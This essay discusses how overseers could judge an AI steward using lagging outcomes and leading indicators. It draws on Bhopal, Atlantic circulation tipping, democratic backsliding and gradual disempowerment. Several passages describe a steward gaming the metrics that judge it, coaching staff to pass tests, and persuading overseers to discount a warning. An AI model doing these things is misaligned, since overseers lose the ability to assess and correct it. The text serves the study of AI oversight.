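# Leading indicators of long-run risk under an AI steward that models the world better than its overseers

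## Judging an AI steward by results: lagging outcomes and leading indicators

An AI steward is an AI system that steers large parts of economic, political or technical life on humanity's behalf. Its overseers are the people and institutions that decide whether it keeps that role, such as a legislature, an international body or an electorate. Nobody has appointed a steward on this scale, and the literature on whether anyone should is young. Most of it uses "handoff" to mean passing decisions from people to AI. The argument for a handoff begins with the claim that if AI systems come to decide better and faster than governments do, keeping people in charge means forgoing those better decisions, and the loss grows as the systems improve.

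In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions once they meet certain conditions. People need strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. The systems must be good at moral philosophy, have steady preferences, stay open to revising their values and be intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They also need a track record, so an AI should do well at something smaller, such as running a company, before it plans for a whole civilization. On this view, people should keep making the gravest decisions themselves for a time, with AI advice. They should hand over power in steps as their confidence grows, and an early handoff should include a legal way to take it back.

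The forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes two risks of such a handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. People may come to depend on a system that could do them grave harm if it chose to. They may also let a perfectly obedient system make decisions based on values or an appetite for risk that they do not share. He compares the second risk to a nonprofit board that hires an honest chief executive, under whom the organization takes gambles that fail badly years later. So judging a steward by its record can mislead people even when the steward is honest.

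### What a good record leaves open

A steward can have a good record while two serious problems, fragility and lock-in, build up without producing any bad results. A system is fragile if it works normally but would fail badly under a plausible shock. Lock-in means that nobody can any longer change some institution, value or distribution of power. An electricity grid that keeps cutting its reserves delivers cheaper power every year until a storm causes blackouts. A constitution that nobody can amend does no visible harm until somebody needs to amend it. Similarly, the legal procedure for reversing an early handoff may remain in law long after anyone is able to use it.

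Success may even increase the fragility. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Three Thoughts on Civilisational Handoff* (2026) argued that after a handoff, people mostly review what the AI systems propose. Reviewing exercises their judgment of other people's solutions but gives them no practice in making a plan and carrying it out under pressure. The reader claimed that the ability to judge difficult work comes from having done comparable work, so people gradually lose competence. As long as the AI systems perform well, no failure exposes the loss, and spending money on redundant human skill looks like waste. This argument rests on plausibility and has no measurements behind it. The post draws a milder conclusion, that AI systems might one day hand decisions back and that people should therefore maintain their decision-making institutions. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk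 from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues for a much broader loss, in which human influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually and permanently disappears.

A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one steward poses no risk of disaster and another poses a risk of 2% a year. The dangerous steward has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. If overseers initially thought they were equally likely to have either steward, after ten clean years they should still think there is about a 45% chance that they have the dangerous one. Over a century, a risk of 2% a year gives an 87% chance of disaster. If the risk starts near zero and grows, the early years are even less informative.

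Trials on low-stakes decisions help less than they seem to in judging an AI steward. A company's mistakes mostly show up within months or a few years, as lost customers or failed products. A run of good results in such a setting is evidence about these quick-to-appear errors, but the worry about stewardship is over errors that take longer to appear.

### Lagging outcomes: hard to fake, and late

A lagging outcome is a result that people measure after the fact, such as deaths or an economic collapse. Lagging outcomes are valuable evidence because many people observe them directly and need hardly any theory to do so. Families know who has died, and workers know that their factory has shut. To conceal a famine, a steward would have to deceive millions of people about how much food they have, which is much harder than misleading a committee about a forecast.

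Existing institutions rely on this merit. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points to central banks, whose officials understand monetary policy far better than most legislators do. Legislators can still hold them to account, partly because everyone can see inflation and partly because legislators have staff economists who can test the bankers' explanations. Rost connects this to the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. In Raz's account, people must be able to assess the authority's track record for themselves, but they don't have to understand its reasoning.

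Outcomes can also overturn an expert estimate with little argument and no rival theory. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, the MIT safety engineer Leveson (2015) cites the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787 airliner. The company had assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of failures over that period would have been about 0.005.

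Judging a steward by results has limits. Observing an outcome takes little theory, but crediting or blaming the steward for it takes much more, because that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A decade of prosperity, for example, might be due partly to the steward, or to luck. Rost expects the comparison to become extremely difficult when the steward's own actions keep changing the conditions it depends on.

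The more serious limit is that results can come too late to use. The battery failures were useful because there were many more flights to come, but an irreversible harm leaves no later case in which to apply the lesson. Bentham's Bulldog, answering worries about misaligned AI, remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved the problem or be dead. That is true, but if they are dead, the result can't help anyone. More usefully, Bentham's Bulldog also expects that once advanced AI exists, people will be able to verify its alignment fairly soon, by observing how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave or by studying its inner workings. They would then be relying on present evidence about later conduct rather than on results.

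### Leading indicators as checks on assumptions

A leading indicator is a present measurement that overseers take as a sign of a later outcome. Leveson's account of what makes one useful comes from the study of industrial accidents. She holds that organizations usually drift towards major accidents over months or years, as conflicting goals weaken their safeguards, and that someone who knew where to look could detect the drift in time.

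She looks for leading indicators in the assumptions behind a system's safety. Every engineered system is safe only if certain assumptions hold, and she defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that one of them has stopped holding or is close to it. In outline, engineers list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They work out how each hazardous state could arise and write down what the design assumes in ruling those scenarios out. They then set a check for each assumption and specify what people must do if the check fails. Her worked example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance device on airliners. Its designers assumed that traffic would not exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and many of the device's calculations depend on that limit. Counting aircraft is therefore a way to monitor TCAS's safety, although a reader who did not know the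 assumption would see the count only as a traffic statistic.

Collecting more metrics does little to make up for not knowing why one collects them. Leveson notes that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss. She also cites the investigation of major incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex, which suggested that firms may be falsely reassured by low rates of personal injury. Slips and falls have mostly different causes from explosions.

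A causal model, a theory of what produces what, links a measurement to a later outcome. Leveson points out that any controller of a process acts on a model of that process, and that accidents often follow when the model does not match the process. When the parachute of NASA's Mars Polar Lander opened, the landing-leg sensors picked up noise. The signal was real, but the software's built-in model wrongly treated it as evidence that the spacecraft had landed. The software therefore switched off the descent engines, and the spacecraft was lost.

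Her evidence is mostly retrospective. Investigators who know the outcome can always find warning signs, and she grants that people often took the same signs for noise beforehand. It is harder to establish how well an assumption-based programme picks out those signs in advance, and nobody has tried one on anything the size of a civilization. Still, the idea applies to AI stewardship. Any safe form of stewardship assumes, among other things, that people can keep water, power and hospitals going if the steward fails or the overseers dismiss it, so the share of those systems that people can run unaided is a natural indicator to watch.

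### The alarm at Bhopal

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very poisonous liquid. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and adds that some unofficial estimates exceed 16,000, because nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town next to the plant. It was clear without any theory that a disaster had happened, but even a lagging outcome like the death toll can be disputed, here by a factor of more than seven.

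Water reacts with MIC and gives off heat, and the reaction is faster in a warmer tank. Cold storage does not prevent the reaction, but a Union Carbide brochure quoted in Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 02* explained that a low temperature gives people more time to detect it and dispose of the material safely. The plant's operating manual therefore told staff to keep the tanks below 5°C and to set an alarm at 11°C. In Leveson's terms, the tank's safety rested on the assumption that its contents were cold enough to leave people time to act, and the alarm was the leading indicator for that assumption.

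In June 1984 the plant shut down the refrigeration unit, probably to save money, according to Leveson. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, reports that the MIC then stayed at about 15 to 20°C until December. An alarm set at 11°C would have sounded continuously for five months. Leveson writes that the plant raised the alarm threshold to suit the warmer tank, but the Bulletin and IChemE's database say the plant disconnected the alarm instead. Disconnection seems more likely, because the Bulletin is closer to the company's records. Either way, the plant gave up its early warning of a reaction just when the idle refrigeration unit, the obvious cause of the warm readings, had made a reaction more dangerous.

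An indicator is of little use to overseers who have no duty to act on it. Other warnings had reached Union Carbide before the leak, without effect. Leveson reports that an audit two years earlier had recorded broken alarms, faulty gauges and most of the practices that later led to the leak, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. A similar accident the year before had killed one person.

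In the last hours, the pressure in the tank rose from 1.1 bar at 10:20 p.m. to 1.7 bar at 11:00, after a change of shift. The operator assumed this was normal, which the Bulletin calls justified because the permitted range was 1.1 to 2.7 bar. It adds that nobody seems to have considered sudden rises, as opposed to the level at any one moment, and that it is unclear whether the new operator knew the earlier figure. By 12:15 a.m. the pressure had reached 3.1 bar, and it then climbed rapidly to 4.8 bar, the top of the gauge. The 11:00 reading would have reassured an operator who watched only for high pressure, but one who watched for fast rises would have had reason to act immediately on an increase of more than half in forty minutes.

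### One reading, two models

Probability theory gives this dependence on a causal model an exact form. Write *m* for a causal model. Then

P(harm | reading) = Σₘ P(harm | reading, m) × P(m | reading)

To use the formula, overseers work out how probable the harm is under each model, given the indicator's reading. They multiply that probability by their credence in the model, which is how strongly they believe it after seeing the reading, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they add up the products. The models must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Nobody can list every possibility, so prudent overseers would reserve some credence for models they have not thought of.

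Once a disaster has happened, the probability of harm is 1 under every model. The credences add up to 1, so the sum weighted by credence is also 1 for this lagging outcome, and no argument about models can change it. Such arguments can change the sum for a leading indicator, because the probability of harm can still differ between models.

In an invented example, a steward has been in charge for some years, and its overseers see the share of essential systems that people can run unaided fall from 60% to 30%. Under model A, people will sooner or later have to take over in a hurry, and with only 30% of systems runnable unaided, the chance of disaster is 20%. Under model B, independent automatic backups would restore service before anyone had to step in, so human skill hardly matters and the chance of disaster is 2%. If the overseers give the two models equal credence, their estimate of the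 risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

Now suppose that the steward presents an analysis in favour of model B, and the overseers lower their credence in model A to 10%. The risk becomes 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%, although the reading has not changed and nobody has trained an engineer or built a backup. If the overseers had decided beforehand to suspend the steward whenever the risk passed 5%, they would have suspended it before the presentation but would keep it afterwards. The decision depends on whether their credence in model A is above or below one in six. Measuring the share more precisely would not help them, because a reading of exactly 30% is compatible with any risk from 2% to 20%.

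Leveson would distrust the percentages. She lists Chernobyl, Challenger and Deepwater Horizon among the disasters in systems for which analysts had calculated an accident probability of one in a billion or less. She would rather ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during a system's lifetime than how likely it is to fail. That removes some false precision, but the answer still depends on which model one believes, since somebody who believes model B will see no need to protect human skills.

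Anyone who wants the overseers to think the risk is low can therefore try to influence either the reading or the overseers' belief in the model. The table adds one more invented figure to the example. With the share back at 60%, model A implies a 5% chance of disaster, and model B still implies 2%.

| Share people can run unaided | Credence in model A | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 11% |
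| 30% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 50% | 3.5% |

A steward can change the reading honestly, because the risk really does fall if people relearn how to run the systems. But it might also coach staff only to pass the annual test. This is a familiar hazard with surrogates, which are quick measurements that stand in for slow outcomes. Rost expects a steward that models the world far better than its overseers to be able to anticipate and shape the metrics others use to judge it, and perhaps to be the only party able to tell whether those metrics still measure what they should.

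Changing the overseers' belief in the model affects how they interpret the measurement without altering the measurement itself. Kokotajlo illustrates how this might feel to overseers with an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast. A human committee has formal authority over a superintelligent system called Safer-4. Whenever the members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree, and in time they stopped objecting. In the story, Safer-4 is far wiser than the committee, and the members may well have been right to give way each time. But a committee that gave way to a mistaken or dishonest steward could remember its meetings the same way.

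## Why theories of fragility and lock-in stay disputed

A steward can persuade its overseers to dismiss a warning only if the evidence leaves room for argument. In some fields it leaves very little. Engineers have flexed thousands of metal samples until they cracked, so nobody could persuade an airline that metal fatigue is harmless. Theories of how a civilization becomes fragile or locked in have never been tested that way, for four reasons.

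One reason these theories stay disputed is that there are few past cases to test them on. Suppose historians know of three collapses of a certain kind, and some indicator rose before all of them. An indicator that rises before only 37% of such collapses would still rise before all three about 5% of the time, so even a perfect record is weak evidence that the indicator is good. Historians also can't tell from these three cases how often the indicator rises when no collapse follows.

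Another reason is delay, since a theory about what a reform does over thirty years has no results until those thirty years have passed. If people heed a warning and no disaster follows, the theory behind it may never get a clear result, because believers credit the precautions and sceptics conclude that there was no danger.

Conditions also change while researchers wait for evidence, so a pattern that held among industrial democracies may not hold in an economy that AI systems run. Finally, people disagree about what they are measuring. Fragility, democracy and human influence have no agreed unit, so two researchers who accept all the same facts can disagree about whether any of the three has changed.

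These difficulties are easiest to see in climate science, which has much better measurements and mathematics than the study of whole societies.

### Why a system near a threshold recovers slowly

*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) uses "tipping point" to mean a shift from one stable state to another when both are possible over some range of conditions. Reversing the shift can take a larger change in conditions than the one that caused it. A society that tipped in this way would have been fragile beforehand and might be close to locked in afterwards.

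A ball in a bowl illustrates the usual theory of early warning. If someone nudges the ball, it rolls back to the bottom. As conditions approach the threshold, the bowl becomes shallower and the ball rolls back more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. At the threshold, the bowl has flattened out on one side and the ball rolls away. Researchers can't see the bowl in a real system, but they can record how the system fluctuates under small random shocks.

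A simple equation shows what to look for in the data. Let *x* be the system's distance from its resting point, and let φ be the fraction of that distance that remains one time step later. Each step also adds a random shock ε with variance σ²:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ

If the variance *V* of *x* is steady, then V = φ²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − φ²). When φ is 0.5, a disturbance halves at every step and the variance is 1.33σ². When φ is 0.9, a disturbance takes between six and seven steps to halve, so shocks pile up and the variance is 5.26σ². The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one value and the next, equals φ in this model. A system approaching a threshold should therefore show rising variance and autocorrelation.

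These signals depend on a theory, although they attract researchers because they seem to need no detailed knowledge of the system. If φ stays at 0.5 but the variance of the shocks quadruples, the variance of *x* rises to 5.33 times the original σ². That is about as high as if φ had risen to 0.9, yet the system recovers as quickly as before. Checking the autocorrelation helps to tell the two cases apart, but autocorrelation can also rise for unrelated reasons, for instance because the shocks have started to last longer.

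Lohmann adds that the signals can appear before mild transitions, or in systems that are becoming more sensitive but have no threshold ahead. A system can also tip without reaching a threshold if conditions change so quickly that its resting point moves faster than it can follow, leaving it outside the range from which it would return. The standard statistics assume that the system stays close to a slowly moving resting point, but greenhouse gas emissions are changing conditions about as fast as most parts of the climate can respond, or faster. Slow recovery also doesn't indicate what state the system will enter next. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have produced four stable states, including some in which only the north or only the south collapses.

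Ecologists have a similar problem and less data. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), most studies of ecological tipping points rest on models, partly because long, good records are rare. It cites a large meta-analysis that rarely detected threshold responses to small changes in outside pressure. Ecosystems may seldom have thresholds, or the records may be too short and noisy to reveal them. Large new datasets should help, according to the review.

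### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold deep water south. It also carries salt north. If the circulation weakens, it carries less salt, which may weaken it further. A major weakening could severely affect temperature, rainfall and sea level, especially in north-western Europe.

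In July 2023 two Copenhagen researchers put a date on its possible collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, had a basic problem of measurement, because continuous direct monitoring began only in 2004. They therefore used a proxy, the surface temperature of a region south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans, so that what remained would reflect the strength of the circulation. They modelled this proxy, *X*, with the equation

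dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

Here *A* and *m* are constants and σdB is random noise. The number λ measures how far the system is from its threshold. It starts below zero, and the stable state disappears when it reaches zero. The system's rate of recovery is 2√(A|λ|), which also falls to zero at the threshold, and the variance is inversely proportional to that rate. So if the noise stays constant and the variance doubles, the rate has halved and a quarter of the original distance to the threshold remains. If the system covered the other three quarters at a steady pace over 100 years, it would reach the threshold in another 33 years at the same pace.

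Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated the noise and the variance from the same record and assumed that λ changes at a constant rate. In their best fit, the approach to collapse started in 1924 and lasts 133 years, which puts the collapse in 2057. A second statistical method gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. Their preprint that April had given an interval of 2034 to 2128. These intervals describe the uncertainty that remains if the model is approximately right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that other mechanisms might be at work, which would make the true uncertainty larger, and that a collapse might be only partial.

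The estimate depends heavily on how Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen corrected the proxy for global warming. Earlier work subtracted the average ocean warming once. They subtracted it twice because northern waters warm faster than average and because doing so best matched separate estimates of the flow from 1957 to 2004. That choice is reasonable, but when they subtracted the warming only once, their estimate shifted by 58 years to 2123, with an interval reaching 2288. Subtracting it three times gave 2068.

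Their method also reacts slowly because every reading needs decades of data. A variance calculated from the years 1970 to 2020, for example, describes conditions around 1995. With a 50-year window, the variance gives a reliable warning only in the middle of the approach to the tipping point. Before that, the rise is too small to distinguish from chance, and later a random fluctuation could tip the system while the data are still being collected. On their figures, the useful period lasts about 40 of the 133 years.

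Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that historical records can't be used to date a collapse. One concern is that the coverage of ocean measurements has changed over time and researchers have filled the gaps in different ways. A change in coverage can alter the variance of a record even if the ocean has not changed. They argue that the uncertainties are too large for an estimate even if the circulation has a tipping point and is approaching it. Their conclusion offers little reassurance, because a collapse could still come early.

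van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) looked for a better indicator in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*. They added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a complex climate model until the circulation collapsed. The usual statistical signals depended on which period before the collapse they analysed. They proposed a physical signal instead, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the collapse. They took reconstructions of the present ocean as evidence that the real circulation is on its way to tipping. This indicator avoids some of the statistical problems but depends more on a specific theory, because it is reliable only if the real circulation would collapse the way the simulated one did.

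Researchers also disagree about how to reconcile observations with models. Observational records suggest that the circulation is losing stability, but the most advanced climate models do not consistently show this. Either researchers are reading too much into the records, or the models are too stable. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues for the latter. It identifies a warning signal in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both sources, but the modelled signal matches the observed one only when the models warm beyond the Paris climate agreement's goal. By contrast, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that recent work has found new mechanisms that should stabilize the circulation. It also reports that none of the latest generation of models in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate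 Change's sixth assessment had an abrupt collapse this century, although the panel had lowered its confidence in that finding.

More direct data will arrive slowly. The modelling study *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* describes the record since 2004 as too short to separate a trend from natural variation. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take at least 29 to 67 years of measurements from the main array of instruments, which means waiting until between 2033 and 2071. The statistical signals may take even longer. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) tested them in a climate model and found that they gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

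Lohmann calls forecasting man-made climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem because researchers can't validate their methods on earlier events of the same kind, as they can with earthquakes or market crashes. He concludes that such forecasts would need a very strong theoretical basis. Theories of how a civilization might fail under an AI steward face the same problem, and they have no equivalent of the Atlantic's salt budget to start from.

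### Whether democracy has declined

Political scientists have many more cases, with nearly two hundred countries and decades of elections, but they still disagree about whether democracy has recently declined worldwide. The main difficulty is deciding what to measure. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, asks experts on each country to rate things that can't be counted directly, such as the independence of judges. Its ratings show a global decline over roughly the past decade, as do several similar indices.

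Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged this picture in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected indicators that need little expert judgment, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the same period. To explain the difference from the expert ratings, they considered whether leaders had turned to subtler methods that only an expert would notice, or whether the experts had become harsher graders, perhaps because of talk of democratic decline. Their simulations supported harsher grading more strongly, but they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a decline that takes judgment to detect.

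Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of them V-Dem researchers, objected in their reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that the countable indicators cover only part of what democracy means and also involve judgment. They found little evidence that expert bias had produced the downturn. Michael Miller argued in another reply, *How Little and Meng's Objective Approach Fails in Democracies* (2024), that the countable indicators work badly in the countries where people worry most about erosion.

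The two sides have trouble settling this partly because the same election result can have different explanations. A president who wins re-election with 55% of the vote may be popular, or may have taken over the television stations. Anyone can count the votes, but deciding between these explanations takes a theory of how media control affects voters. Like other lagging outcomes, countable results are hard to bias but may not change until a leader has made defeat unlikely. The experts' ratings could show the damage earlier, if the experts are right about which changes matter and keep their standards constant.

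If the experts are right, incumbents in the countries they marked down should become harder to remove over the following elections. But one defeat would prove little, because an unpopular government can lose even an election tilted in its favor. Evidence would also accumulate slowly, since elections come only every four or five years. Overseers who wanted a leading indicator of political lock-in would have to choose between these kinds of measure before that evidence came in.

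### How people might lose influence to AI

There is far less data on whether people could gradually lose control of their societies to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, without assuming that any AI system plots to seize power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well now. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without intending to, because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on taxpayers, for example, has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

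On this account, AI weakens both kinds of control when it replaces people at work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' goodwill less, and people without wages have less money to steer the market with. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing whatever these institutions already reward, including things that harm people. Losses in one area then spread to others. Companies that gain from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to protect human jobs by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if this goes far enough, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

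The theory's central mechanism is the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues write that the effect of human participation is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence". Even past tyrannies needed soldiers, farmers and clerks. Oil states, whose governments can fund themselves without relying on their citizens' taxes, are perhaps the nearest comparison, but people still staff their ministries and armies.

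People with different theories would disagree about what a fall in workers' share of national income means. In the United States that share has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If it fell to 20%, they would take this as a sign that people were losing their leverage, even if living standards were rising. They expect economic growth could mask the loss for some time, while people live well on investments or a basic income. Somebody who thinks votes and property rights are enough to protect people would consider the same fall harmless, or even good, because people would have to work less.

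Critics have also disputed the mechanism itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contends that its most convincing versions either require misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue the wrong aims, or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. The dispute affects which indicators are useful, because if the real danger is a small ruling group, a count of the decisions people make could look healthy even if the same three people made all of them.

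Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. He argues that they contain only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as passive. He thinks people who lose work or autonomy are likely to organize, as the Luddites did in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did in their 2023 strike over AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, whose institutions differ, so he doubts that any loss of influence would be uniform and global.

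Jedlička's examples make a smooth decline less plausible, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. He notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. To explain why people might not notice and coordinate, Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one part of society undermines defences in the others. The main question is whether resistance works because people are numerous and determined or because others need their labour, as an employer needs striking workers. These explanations are hard to separate historically, since almost every movement that won had both numbers and labour to withhold.

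Jedlička's argument also suggests that the process would be hard to track, because people act on their interpretation of events. He points to economic indices and models that help bring about what they describe. A widely published index of human disempowerment could provoke protests that stop the trend, or convince people that resisting is pointless. Either way, people's use of the index would change how it relates to the eventual outcome.

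### Which theory each metric needs

Several groups have proposed ways to measure the loss of human influence. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. Treating growth in these indicators as a warning assumes that AI's influence replaces human influence rather than adding to it.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* challenges that assumption. If programmers use AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may simply be building more of what they want. Adoption figures look the same in both cases. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. It also proposes measuring whether people can predict what a system will do, whether they report feeling disempowered, and whether they approve AI decisions without properly checking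 them. An organization could test how well reviewers check decisions by inserting bad ones into their queues and counting how many they catch.

These are better measures, but each still depends on a theory:

- Predictability is a good sign only if it gives people some control. A prisoner can predict when the cell door will open.
- Self-reports assume that people would notice their loss of influence, which prosperity might prevent.
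- Planted errors test whether a reviewer can spot a mistake and flag it. One needs a further theory that the institution would then act. A commenter on the post points out that it might not, for example because it fears legal liability.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more precise approach using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would end that ability. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

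An invented example shows how these measures behave. A board of five decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal coalition, giving ten in all. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
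| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so their size can't serve as a warning. Their composition is much more informative. Once AI systems hold two seats, only one group of people can still decide without AI support. Once they hold three, the AI systems can decide on their own and people no longer can. Somebody who knew the voting rule could foresee this by counting the coalitions.

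The number of seats people hold may not reflect their real influence, though. Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways people can lose influence. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain decision-making power themselves, or AI systems may control which options reach the people who decide. In the third case, people could hold all five seats and the table would stay on its first row. The same would be true of a committee that always ends up agreeing with its AI adviser. To use the coalition measures, overseers therefore need a theory of who really shapes the choices, which the formal rules can't provide.

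The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux treat distance from that state as distance from irreversibility. This distance is well defined, but whether people could regain control from a given point depends on facts outside the mathematics, such as whether they have kept the necessary skills and institutions. Moon and Boudreaux recognize this and recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making.

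In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index that would combine several measures of how much power groups such as technology companies, governments and civil society have over one another in the development and use of AI. The index is still a concept, and they want a panel of experts and affected groups to choose the final indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. They cite V-Dem as a precedent for an overall measure, and their index could face a similar dispute over expert judgment.

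The index covers only one actor's power over another, and its designers acknowledge that power has no single best definition. They also leave out the power of the algorithms themselves. The index is therefore useful to someone who fears that a few companies or governments will control AI. It would be much less useful for judging an AI steward that gained influence over all of these groups equally, because the disparities between them might not change. Combining several kinds of power into one number also requires deciding how much weight to give each. If a company's wealth rises while its legal privileges shrink, the result depends on those weights, and there is no past case of AI-driven lock-in to help choose them.

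### Lock-in without a precedent

The lack of past cases is most serious for theories of permanent lock-in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the best-known argument that such lock-in is possible. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

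The argument starts with the claim that digital error correction can preserve a detailed description of some values almost perfectly, and that copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. An institution must then keep acting on those values. Human officials have desires of their own, but AI systems could do all of the institution's work if researchers had learned to align them. If some systems drifted from the original values as they learned, the institution could consult freshly reset copies, have many systems vote or keep retesting each one. Finally, the institution must survive. If it had uncontested economic and military dominance, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a competing power.

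Forethought claims that lock-in is feasible but does not strongly claim that it is likely. Even the feasibility claim depends on some uncertain steps. Forethought argues that people could solve the alignment problem with enough time and effort, but does not predict that they will. It also thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

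History offers little direct evidence about how long institutions stabilised by AGI would last. Sceptics of lock-in might cite the fact that every empire has eventually fallen or changed beyond recognition. That is good evidence about institutions made of people, whose leaders die, whose heirs want different things and whose soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. But Forethought argues that AGI could remove much of this instability, so the fall of past empires does not refute its argument. Its supporters have no example of an AGI-stabilised institution that has lasted, so both sides have to argue from mechanisms.

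Even the definition of stability requires evidence that nobody has. Forethought counts an institution as very stable if it has a very high probability of lasting for a very long time. It explains this probability by imagining an extremely well-informed observer who has watched the history of millions of civilizations like ours. The definition is clear, but people have seen only part of the history of one such civilization.

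Forethought says that a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out shrinks greatly. This definition covers human extinction, but it is broader than states nobody can change. It would also cover a world in which free people had debated a moral question for centuries and nearly all reached the same answer. Forethought adds that some stability may be necessary to preserve humane values or liberal democracy. An indicator of how hard institutions are to change would therefore rise both when a tyrant entrenched himself and when a country protected its courts from tyrants. Overseers would need to decide which institutions should be hard to change before they could treat a rise as a warning.

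One measure the argument suggests is the share of military and police work that AI systems could carry on if every human officer refused. If Forethought is right, a rising share would be a serious warning, because human refusal has helped end bad regimes. Someone who expects the AI systems to drift, or new rivals to appear, would agree that the regime was becoming more dangerous but not that it was becoming permanent. Waiting would not settle the dispute soon, because although a collapse would show that the regime had not been permanent, one that had lasted fifty years could still fall later.

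## How an indicator can improve while the long-run risk does not

Overseers will have to choose indicators and judge the steward by them before researchers settle such disputes, and that choice affects what the steward does. If the steward's position depends on an indicator, or if the overseers keep only the policies that improve it, the indicator may improve for reasons that have little to do with the long-run risk. Medicine offers the best evidence on this problem, because regulators have sometimes approved drugs based on a quick measurement and learned only later how many patients died.

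### What a valid surrogate has to do

In trials of heart drugs, researchers can use blood pressure as a quick surrogate for survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, thought that a close correlation with the outcome was not enough to justify trusting a surrogate. He required that a test of whether the treatments affect the surrogate also be a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome.

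His working condition is that once researchers know the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment. With *A* for the treatment, *S* for the history of the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome, this means

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

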